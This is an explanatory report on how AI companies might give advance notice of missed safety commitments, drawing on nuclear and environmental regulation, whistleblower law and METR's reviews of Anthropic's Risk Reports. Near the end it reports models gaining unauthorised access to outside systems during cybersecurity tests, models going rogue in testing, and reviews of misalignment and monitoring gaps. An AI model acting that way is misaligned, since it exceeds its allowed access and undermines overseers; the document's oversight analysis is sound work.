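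Individuals can also be fined. Saunders's *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings* reports that the FCA found BancTrust's chief executive had negligently failed to disclose three matters. The FCA relied on rules that apply a duty like Principle 11 to individual managers. Smaller firms can lose their right to operate. In *Dania Money Transfer Ltd* (2026), the FCA cancelled a payment firm's registration because the firm had lost a required anti-money-laundering registration. The firm had also failed to report that loss.

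A firm that does report receives no immunity, but it can hope for leniency. Mondaq's *Doing the right thing* explains that in the 2026 Sapia case, early admissions and prompt information appear to have earned the firm favourable treatment. But the FCA credited Sapia for cooperating during an investigation, which gives firms less encouragement to report a breach in advance than a promised discount would.

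### How a nuclear plant asks for more time

The licence of an American nuclear plant includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work and how long the plant may run without it. If the operators can't repair the equipment in time, they usually have to shut the plant down. Shutting down can create risk because the change in operation may strain safety systems, so it is sometimes safer to run for another day with a broken part than to obey the licence.

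The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out a procedure for these cases in *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023). The plant asks the NRC not to enforce a particular requirement for a limited period. It must show that it could not reasonably have avoided the problem, that there isn't time to amend the licence, and that it understands the cause. It must also describe the repairs and the measures that will reduce the risk in the meantime.

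The plant can support its case with a calculation. Let R₁ be the yearly rate of reactor core damage with the equipment out of service, R₀ the normal rate, and T the length of the requested period in years. The added probability of core damage is:

(R₁ − R₀) × T

The NRC's guideline is that this should be no more than 5 in 10 million. The guideline for a similar calculation, covering a large early release of radiation, is 5 in 100 million. The NRC does not treat these figures as strict limits, and a plant may instead make a defensible argument without numbers. NRC analysts do their own risk assessment, and inspectors check the plant's statements against its records and equipment as far as they can.

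A nuclear plant operator that thinks complying with its licence would be more dangerous than violating it must persuade the NRC, and must keep complying until it succeeds. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it also argued that compliance could be more dangerous, but it made that judgement itself.

The NRC also won't grant discretion after a violation has occurred or to make up for a plant's poor planning. A plant that had time to seek an amendment may not wait until discretion is the only option left. The AI company with the late hardware would probably be refused discretion, because it knew about the delay in March and the NRC would ask why it had waited until late August to change its commitment.

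The NRC estimates that a request takes an average of 150 hours of work, but a plant can start the process with much less. In January 2026 Cailyn Ludwig, who works on licensing for the owner of the Millstone 3 reactor, emailed the NRC a draft request and promised to confirm by seven in the morning whether the company would need a meeting. A plant can easily withdraw an early warning like this if the repair succeeds.

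Requests are rare. The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists five notices in 2024 and two in 2025, up to early December. It marks only two entries since 2000 as denied. The list probably makes approval look easier than it is, because plants discuss problems with NRC staff beforehand and can drop a request that seems likely to be denied.

### The generators at Hope Creek

The Hope Creek plant in New Jersey used the procedure on 31 January 2025. It has four emergency diesel generators, which power safety equipment if the grid fails. Generator A was already out of service for planned maintenance when the plant declared generator D inoperable at 7:35 that morning. The licence allowed two hours to restore one of the two and another twelve to shut down, so the shutdown deadline was 9:35 p.m.

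According to the NRC's *Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025), the agency first heard at about noon that the plant might request enforcement discretion. At 8:15 p.m. the plant began reducing power in case the NRC refused. At 8:30 it joined a call with the NRC and asked for 28 more hours to finish work on generator A. The NRC agreed at about 9:15, but the plant had generator A working again at 9:21 and did not use the extra time.

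The plant calculated that 28 hours would add 3.0 in 10 million to the probability of core damage and 3.7 in 100 million to the probability of a large early release. If those risks grew steadily with time, the core damage guideline would have allowed about 47 hours and the release guideline about 38. The NRC could therefore see how far the plant was below each guideline, which nobody could do for OpenAI's missing safeguards against misalignment.

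The notice gave the NRC more than nine hours to prepare, but the plant had seen signs of trouble eight days before. The NRC's *Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025), an inspection report from August, reconstructs what happened:

- On 23 January a test of generator D showed a pressure difference of 13 pounds per square inch across an oil filter. Anything above 10 called for a written notification, but staff did not write one.
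- On 26 January operators drained about half a litre of water from part of the generator's oil system. A supervisor suggested testing the main oil supply for water, then decided with the shift manager that this was unnecessary.
- Just after midnight on 27 January the plant took generator A out of service anyway. Later that morning engineers asked for the same oil test, and nobody did it.
- At about 12:30 p.m. on 31 January, results arrived from an oil sample taken on the 23rd. It contained 35,980 parts per million of water, about 36 times the plant's own fault limit.

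In a letter of 4 September, also titled *Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025), the NRC issued a notice of violation for failing to find and fix the problem promptly. It rated the failure "White", meaning low to moderate safety significance, and announced an additional inspection but no fine. The NRC had excused the plant in advance for missing the deadline, but still held it responsible for the mistakes that caused it to do so. According to the NRC's *More About Notices of Enforcement Discretion*, the agency normally takes action over such root causes if they involved violations.

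Inspectors could trace the mistakes because operators had recorded pressures, alarms and samples with dates and times. The inspectors could also compare these records with limits the plant had set before the trouble began. To investigate a missed AI safeguard the same way, a reviewer would need the security and testing teams' dated forecasts, including any that managers rejected.

NRC fines are small. In 2024, the NRC proposed penalties in only 14 of its 73 more serious enforcement actions, for a total of $188,000. A shutdown costs much more, since a 1,200-megawatt reactor earns about $1.15 million a day at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour. The operator has a strong reason to speak up before the deadline because it cannot legally keep the plant running by staying silent, whereas an AI company that says nothing can usually still launch on time.

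### Whether self-reporting changes what companies do

Most of the relevant research concerns an EPA policy, in place since 1995, that reduces or waives penalties for companies that discover their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. The policy does not cover violations found through monitoring that a permit requires.

In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. A large number of self-reports is therefore poor evidence that a regulator is learning about the worst problems. This doesn't prove that companies were hiding serious violations, since a company's own audit may be better at finding missing forms. Anthropic's list of shortfalls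 in October 2024 likewise mixed a three-day delay with the more important failure to establish a safety buffer, and simply counting the items would give both equal weight.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied why facilities report their own violations, using records of disclosures and data on inspections, enforcement and state laws. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and if the law protected them from prosecution for what they disclosed. Voluntary reporting therefore seems to depend on a credible threat of being caught, as economic models of self-reporting also predict. That threat is weak for most AI safety commitments.

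*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by the same researchers, compared facilities that had disclosed a violation with similar facilities that had not, before and after the disclosure. The disclosing facilities improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and regulators shifted enforcement effort away from them. But these facilities had chosen to report, so the policy may not have caused all of the improvement. For example, a new manager who took the rules seriously might have both disclosed old violations and prevented new ones.

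All three studies concern violations that had already happened, so they do not show whether a duty to report expected violations prevents them, or whether it leads employees to avoid writing down their doubts. At Hope Creek, staff failed to write a required notification even though the plant had a detailed reporting system and NRC inspectors based on site.

### What carries over to AI

The most important difference is that an AI company can usually amend its framework whenever its board agrees, whereas a factory can't raise its own pollution limit and a nuclear plant can't give itself another 28 hours. A notice duty copied directly from a water permit would therefore miss planned revisions, because the company could change the commitment first and then comply with it. The duty would have to cover plans to amend the framework.

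AI companies also don't need a licence to release a model in the United States, so a regulator can't threaten to revoke one. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, which is closer to a licensing agency's power, but it has few staff to evaluate models. Few safety commitments set a limit as clear as a concentration in micrograms or a deadline of 9:35 p.m., and when the limit is vague, a company can sincerely believe it has nothing to report.

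Enforcement discretion has value because the NRC could otherwise punish the plant, and because the NRC can refuse to grant it. When an AI company's own board waives a safeguard, it is only revising or ignoring its own rule.

Companies could adopt several other features more easily. Like a water permit, a company's framework could state that announcing an expected failure does not suspend the commitment. The company could also make notice a condition of using an exception. For example, OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals requires the company to acknowledge publicly if it lowers its safeguards. OpenAI could add a requirement to announce its intention at least ten days before lowering them. Outsiders could check compliance by comparing the date of the announcement with the date of the change.

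When a water permit contains a schedule of interim steps, the holder must report within 14 days of each date whether it met the requirement. If OpenAI had attached yearly amounts to its computing pledge, a similar rule would have required OpenAI to report publicly in July 2024, whether or not journalists had found sources inside the company. The report would have come after the missed date but three years before the pledge ended.

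The British test of probability and severity could also work without a licence, because staff can use it to assess uncertain forecasts. A company could require its teams to report a small chance of a catastrophic failure sooner than a large chance of a trivial one. Without a regulator, the company would have to name someone else to receive those reports, and that person would need access to the forecasts and enough independence from the people planning the launch.

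## Internal reporting channels and whistleblower protection

Anthropic's closest equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who receives reports from staff who suspect that the company is not following its scaling policy. In the hardware example, an engineer learns on 3 March that a delivery will be late, but nobody quantifies the risk until 14 April. For those six weeks, what the company knows about the problem is mostly the engineer's doubt. Whether anyone acts on that doubt depends on whom she can report it to and what could happen to her if she does.

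### Reporting a concern at Anthropic

Anthropic published its RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026. Suppose the engineer's company had copied it.

Her easiest option is to ask about the problem informally, which does not start an investigation. This suits an early doubt, because she may have misread the clause, or a colleague may know of another supplier. But because nobody has to reach a conclusion, the matter can be dropped if the person she asks is busy with the launch.

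To start an investigation, she has to make a formal report by email or through a hotline. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a commentary by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, explains that Anthropic takes anonymous reports through a tool from an outside company, NAVEX. She could use it from her own phone, attach documents, and log in later with a password to answer questions without giving her name.

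By default, reports are investigated by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was co-founder Jared Kaplan. The officer is a sensible person to tell about an early doubt, because he can ask the testing team for its forecast and consider the two together. He is less suitable after 20 May, when executives have decided to launch without the security standard, because he may have taken part in that decision. According to AIWI, reports about the officer's behaviour go to Anthropic's president instead. The president is independent of the officer but is part of the management that plans launches.

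The board receives an update every quarter. If the last one was on 2 March, the next would come on 2 June, 13 days after the executives made their decision. Anthropic also says it "may" notify the public, which leaves the choice to the company.

The procedure covers suspected noncompliance, but in March nobody has failed to comply. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three staff channels: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use, a general forum for concerns and suggested safety improvements, and the anonymous channel for potential violations of the scaling policy. The engineer has no incident or violation to report, so her doubt fits best in the forum, which is the least formal of the three.

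The December version of the procedure applied while the scaling policy still contained the commitment to pause. The February revision aligned the procedure with version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped that commitment. An employee who believed in January 2026 that Anthropic would carry on without the promised safeguards could have argued that this was a compliance issue. By March, the same belief mostly concerned Anthropic's recommendations for the industry. An employee who doubts that the company will reach a goal in its non-binding Frontier Safety Roadmap also has little to report formally, unless Anthropic describes its progress misleadingly in a Risk Report.

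AIWI welcomed the December policy as the first that a major AI company had published without pressure from a scandal or a regulator, but called it partial. Other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that Anthropic had not published, and AIWI found it confusing how the policies relate. It also could not tell how far the procedure covers research partners and other non-employees, or which law supports Anthropic's statement that raising a compliance concern internally is legally protected. The legal basis matters to the engineer because a company can withdraw a protection that exists only in its own policy.

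Anthropic promised to monitor the procedure and to have people inside and outside the company review it. AIWI also wants it to regularly publish figures such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how often people who report suffer retaliation. Anthropic has given METR some information about use of the channel, but only informally.

Such figures would help staff judge whether internal reporting is safe. AIWI cites data from the SEC's whistleblower programme, in which 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. These percentages describe different groups, so comparing them gives only a rough indication of the risk. If the groups were the same, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer documented retaliation as those who did not. Part of the difference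 is unavoidable, since a company can only retaliate against someone it knows about.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024, after a scandal over its exit agreements. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework directs staff to that policy if they have concerns about violations of the framework or about how the company is implementing it. Reports about implementation are useful as early warnings, because a late safeguard is an implementation problem before it is a violation. In autumn 2025, an employee could have used the policy to report that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use would not meet the standard for safeguards against misalignment. The public does not know whether anyone did.

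According to AIWI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published either no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one by December 2025. Outside lawyers and researchers therefore cannot point out weaknesses in the unpublished rules, though the companies' internal channels may work well.

### Whom California protects

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that every employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law to a government agency or to a colleague with authority to deal with it. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, this protection covers reports that such a developer is violating its own framework. Before SB 53 took effect, following a framework was voluntary, and a government agency had little apparent reason to investigate a breach.

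Employees who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law are protected only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI considers this boundary unclear and expects that courts may have to settle it. Critical safety incidents include thefts of model weights that lead to injury or loss of property, so a security engineer has a good claim to be covered, while a sales employee who learns of the same danger probably does not.

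Contractors have no protection under either heading, although AI companies often hire them to test models and safeguards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier draft described protection for employees generally, not just a narrower group of them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

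Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response, and it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report. If the engineer filed on 3 March, she would have two updates by early May and could take the matter to the state if she found them unconvincing.

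However, SB 53 sets two standards of belief. An employee may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also has "reasonable cause to believe" it. Suppose the engineer relies on a rumour from the supplier, and her manager works out who she is and demotes her. She used the channel properly, but a court might decide that a rumour was not reasonable cause. LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly stop companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters. If only four people know about the late hardware, her manager could easily identify her.

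Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove that it would have treated her the same way without the report. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, one hundredth of the maximum for a company that breaks SB 53's other rules, so any real deterrent would have to come from the employee's lawsuit.

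### Whether California protects a forecast

The wording of SB 53 mostly weighs against protecting an engineer who reports an expected deviation. In the text reproduced by FindLaw, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company "has violated" the law or that its activities "pose a specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. A forecast in March that the company will miss a commitment in September does not show that it has already violated the law.

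The engineer has a better argument under the danger test, but only after the model has been tested. On 3 March nobody knows whether the model will cross the threshold. By 20 May the tests show that it has, and its weights are already on the company's servers without the promised protection. The engineer could then argue that the danger exists before the launch. A court would have to decide whether that danger is substantial, given the earlier estimate that a catastrophic attack remains very unlikely even without the standard. LawAI also criticises SB 53 for not protecting people who warn that a critical safety incident may happen, even if they do so internally.

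A forecast can still be evidence of something the company has already done. If, despite its forecast, the company assured legislators in late April that the standard would be ready, that statement may have been misleading and therefore unlawful. Any employee could report it and use the forecast as proof. An older section of California's Labor Code also protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that "would result in a violation" of the law. If a manager asked the engineer in August to certify the launch, she could refuse, provided the launch would break the law. It might not break the law if the executives had weakened the clause first.

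California law does not protect an engineer just for reporting that she expects a breach. She is protected only if she reports a present danger or an existing violation, and it may be months before either occurs.

### The European directive and the AI Office's channel

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 explicitly protects people who report breaches that "are very likely to occur", as well as breaches that have already occurred. It covers reports based on reasonable suspicion as well as proof. The directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

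The 42% chance of a deviation on 14 April would hardly count as very likely. The 70% chance on 20 May, together with the executives' decision to launch anyway, gives the engineer a much better case. When she reports, she needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true, so she would not lose protection if the hardware arrived early after all.

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers an expected breach only if it would be a breach of EU law, and a company that fails to keep a promise in its framework does not automatically breach the AI Act. Failing to meet a security standard might breach it, because the Act requires adequate protection of the most capable models against theft. The directive also covers conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of EU rules, which could include some deviations that follow only the letter of those rules. But it would not protect an employee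 who reports that the company is likely to drop a voluntary promise that goes beyond the law.

The directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, former staff, shareholders and job applicants. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI points out that SB 53 leaves relatives out, which could discourage staff from reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. Under the directive, an organisation must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond on the substance within three months of the acknowledgement. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or there is imminent danger to the public interest.

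An engineer does not have to report internally before going to the AI Office. The Office's channel, which opened in November 2025, lets people with a professional connection to a model provider report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously. The Office can then send them questions and updates through an encrypted system. A report could give officials a reason to ask for a company's assessment of expected non-adherence under the European Code.

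An engineer in San Francisco could also use the channel, but she would have weaker protection. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and she would struggle to enforce a European court's order against an employer in California.

### The proposed federal law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan Senate bill led by Chuck Grassley, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report certain kinds of AI problems to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers. They would need to reasonably believe that the problem exists.

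One is an "AI violation", meaning a violation of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI "may pose" to public safety, public health or national security. Breaching a company's framework does not by itself violate federal law. But if managers received the security team's forecast in April and did nothing, the engineer could report that failure before the company missed the date. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider the coverage of such dangers the bill's most important feature, because many serious AI risks are not yet illegal. They also note that the threshold is much lower than SB 53's test of catastrophic risk.

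The other is an "AI security vulnerability", meaning any failure or lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to steal advanced AI technology. The engineer could report at once if the late hardware leaves a valuable model poorly protected in March, but if the company has not yet built the model, she would only be predicting a lapse.

The table applies the deciding words of each law to three dates in the example.

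| Law | What the report must concern | Doubt on 3 March | Forecast of 14 April | Decision of 20 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company "has violated" the Act, or its activities "pose" a catastrophic danger | Not protected | Probably not protected | Possibly, as a present danger |
| EU directive | A breach of EU law that has occurred or is "very likely to occur" | Not protected | Probably not protected | Probably, if the launch would breach the AI Act |
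| Federal bill | A failure to respond to a danger that AI "may pose", or a security lapse | Only if a valuable model is already exposed | Possibly, if managers ignore the forecast | Probably |

Under the bill, an employee who wins a retaliation case could get her job back, twice her lost pay and compensation for other losses. She would complain first to the Department of Labor and could generally go to a federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Employment contracts could not waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

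Legisletter's *S. 1792* records that the bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on 15 May 2025 and lists no later action. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always tries to pass. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. As of August 2026 none of these proposals had become law. S. 1792 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

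Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced another proposal in October, to protect employees who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the FTC's jurisdiction. This could help an employee who knows that their company is deceiving customers about its safeguards.

The SEC's whistleblower programme already covers a possible violation of securities law that "is about to occur". If the engineer worked for a listed company and saw a draft quarterly report in which the company promised investors it would meet the security standard on time, she could report this to the SEC before the company filed it. The programme would not help her if the company planned to say nothing about the delay and had no duty to disclose it.

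### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

The campaign for these laws grew out of a dispute at OpenAI in 2024. The company had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to disparage it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. The agreements may also have delayed the news about OpenAI's computing pledge, since some of Kahn's sources feared losing their equity.

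In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws covered only illegal conduct. They asked companies to create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. A route to an independent organisation would suit reports of anticipated deviations well, because an outside expert could check the employee's forecast without publishing it.

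The next month, it became public that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up their right to whistleblower awards. SEC rules prohibit companies, including private ones, from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees waive such awards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the complaint is known.

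SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. The ban applies only to protected disclosures, so a confidentiality agreement could still cover an engineer's early forecast of a deviation from the safety framework.

### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

Two resignations in autumn 2026 drew far more attention than an internal report would have. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced in September that he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes his statement that "neither company is acting responsibly". Without calling the companies' safety work fake, Coxon argued that it was inadequate for the pressure it was under, and that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they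 expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Of the two statements, Hubinger's is closer to advance notice because he was forecasting his own team's work while still in the job. But the forecast concerned an unsolved research problem, and he did not link it to any commitment with a date.

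David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he had written the safety reports for 12 launches and thought the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and cited its failure to stop its models from going rogue during testing. Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) reports that he told NPR the company's "culture is broken". OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

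In these accounts, both men publicly gave their general judgement of a company, but neither identified a commitment that the company expected to miss. Robinson would have been well placed to do so, because the person who writes a safety report has to find out which safeguards are ready. A regulator who read that OpenAI's culture was broken would not know what to ask for. A specific disclosure, such as "The monitor promised for June will not work until August", would be much more useful, but confidentiality agreements usually cover that kind of detail.

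Two days before Robinson's essay, OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company found that they had acted "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. They had allegedly shared information with an outside AI safety group, according to *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* (Washenko, 2026). SB 53 does not protect disclosures to such a group, even if they concern a catastrophic danger. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals showed why self-policing is dangerous.

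Companies also dismiss people for reasons unrelated to their warnings, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a dismissal was retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Whatever the reason for the firing, it may have made her former colleagues more reluctant to object.

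### Noise and leaks

A channel for vague doubts may produce more reports than a company wants, but checking them internally takes little work. In the earlier example, four of the forty doubts raised each year were followed by missed dates. If the officer spent three hours checking each doubt, the work would take 120 hours a year, or 30 hours for each real problem. A wrong doubt can end with a phone call to the supplier, while a false alarm that the company has to publish is a greater burden.

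Leaks are a more serious concern. A thief who read a report about late security hardware would learn where the company is weak and for how long. The risk grows with the number of people who can read the report, and an employee with a grievance could present an ordinary delay as a scandal. These are good reasons to limit who receives early doubts, and to protect reports to a regulator or a vetted reviewer before protecting reports to the press. A company should still have a channel, because employees who cannot get an answer inside the company have more reason to go outside it. The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted public disclosure only as a last resort.

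Supporters of the federal bill make a similar case for involving the government early. One of them, quoted by Senator Coons (2025), called the bill a "safety valve" that would bring concerns to regulators "before they spiral into preventable harm". The bill requires a reasonable belief, which would filter out some poorly founded reports. A rumour would rarely meet that standard, but a dated forecast from the security team probably would.

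Companies have another reason to discourage written doubts. Once the engineer's report reaches management, the company can no longer claim that it did not know. That knowledge may oblige it to start an assessment under the European Code or, if it is a listed company, to warn investors. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that she raise her doubts in conversation. A company that wanted the warning could instead require managers to record every doubt about a safety deadline, with a date and a rough probability, and send it to the officer within a week. Reporting her doubts on 3 March would then be part of the engineer's job, and she would not have to decide whether to become a whistleblower.

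## METR's outside reviews of Anthropic

An outside reviewer can find managers' recorded doubts about safety deadlines without waiting for an employee to come forward. METR, the evaluator that set out the idea of scaling policies in 2023, reviewed several of Anthropic's accounts of its own safety in 2026. By autumn it had what it called "unprecedented access" to the company's internal data, but it could check some statements much better than others.

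### When Anthropic has to invite a reviewer

Under version 3.4 of its scaling policy, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review in other cases, though that review may be private.

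This rule is partly circular, because if Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, no one outside the company has to check that conclusion under this rule. The November statement in the prospectus may not trigger a review either, because it concerned expected progress, not a particular model. Anthropic says it is cautious because no well-established organisations do this kind of work. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

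Anthropic chooses the reviewer, but the Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, and their success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with them. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there.

The reviewer receives the Risk Report within a week after the board and the Trust do. Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and it can divide the sections among several reviewers. It then asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. They may not disclose confidential details such as a model's size, but they may criticise the report, the redactions and Anthropic's conduct during the review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before the review starts. The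 comments could arrive 37 days after the board receives the report, and Anthropic says it may later require reviewers to finish before the board does.

Anthropic separately commits to commissioning an outside check, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The checker could confirm, for example, that Anthropic logged its policy changes and gave the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees. If a safeguard were three months late, the checker might ask whether the next Risk Report mentioned the delay, but would not judge whether the delay was dangerous. Anthropic does not promise in the policy to publish the results, so the public might not learn what a check found.

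### A miscounted answer and a missing set of transcripts

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if a tenth of all staff thought the model could do the work, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

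In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of progress. METR published its reviews of the original text and a revised draft together, as it had done in March for Anthropic's report on sabotage risk (METR, 2026). Publishing both reviews preserves a record of the mistakes a company made before outside review.

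Preparing for an outside review can also uncover incidents that a company has missed. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company discovered in August while assembling material for METR. This was apparently the first time staff had needed a complete collection. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

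### October: agreement that the risk was low

METR's October review covered the part of the August Risk Report about misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that its tests had missed. Anthropic also expected its safeguards to prevent much of the harm if a model did misbehave.

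Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

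METR's reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

That last doubt greatly reduces what a reader can learn from the report. Suppose a reader initially sees a 10% chance that the risk is higher than Anthropic thinks. If Anthropic's methods would indicate a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 80% of the time when it is higher, a reassuring report should lower the reader's estimate only to about 8.6%.

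An argument based on limited capabilities also gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic will have to rely more on monitoring and training, the parts of its case that METR found less convincing. Outsiders would want to know whether those will be good enough in time, but they can't learn that from a review of the models that existed in July.

Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold them, since details of a gap in monitoring could help someone exploit it. But without METR's access, the public would not have known that the published evidence was too favourable. Readers still don't know what the weakness was or whether Anthropic has fixed it.

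### November: how fast research was accelerating

METR's next assessment was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the METR staff did not try the unreleased models themselves and had not asked to.

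METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could include models that Anthropic never released, dating each one by when most employees gained access to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue for a single jump instead of a lasting acceleration. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

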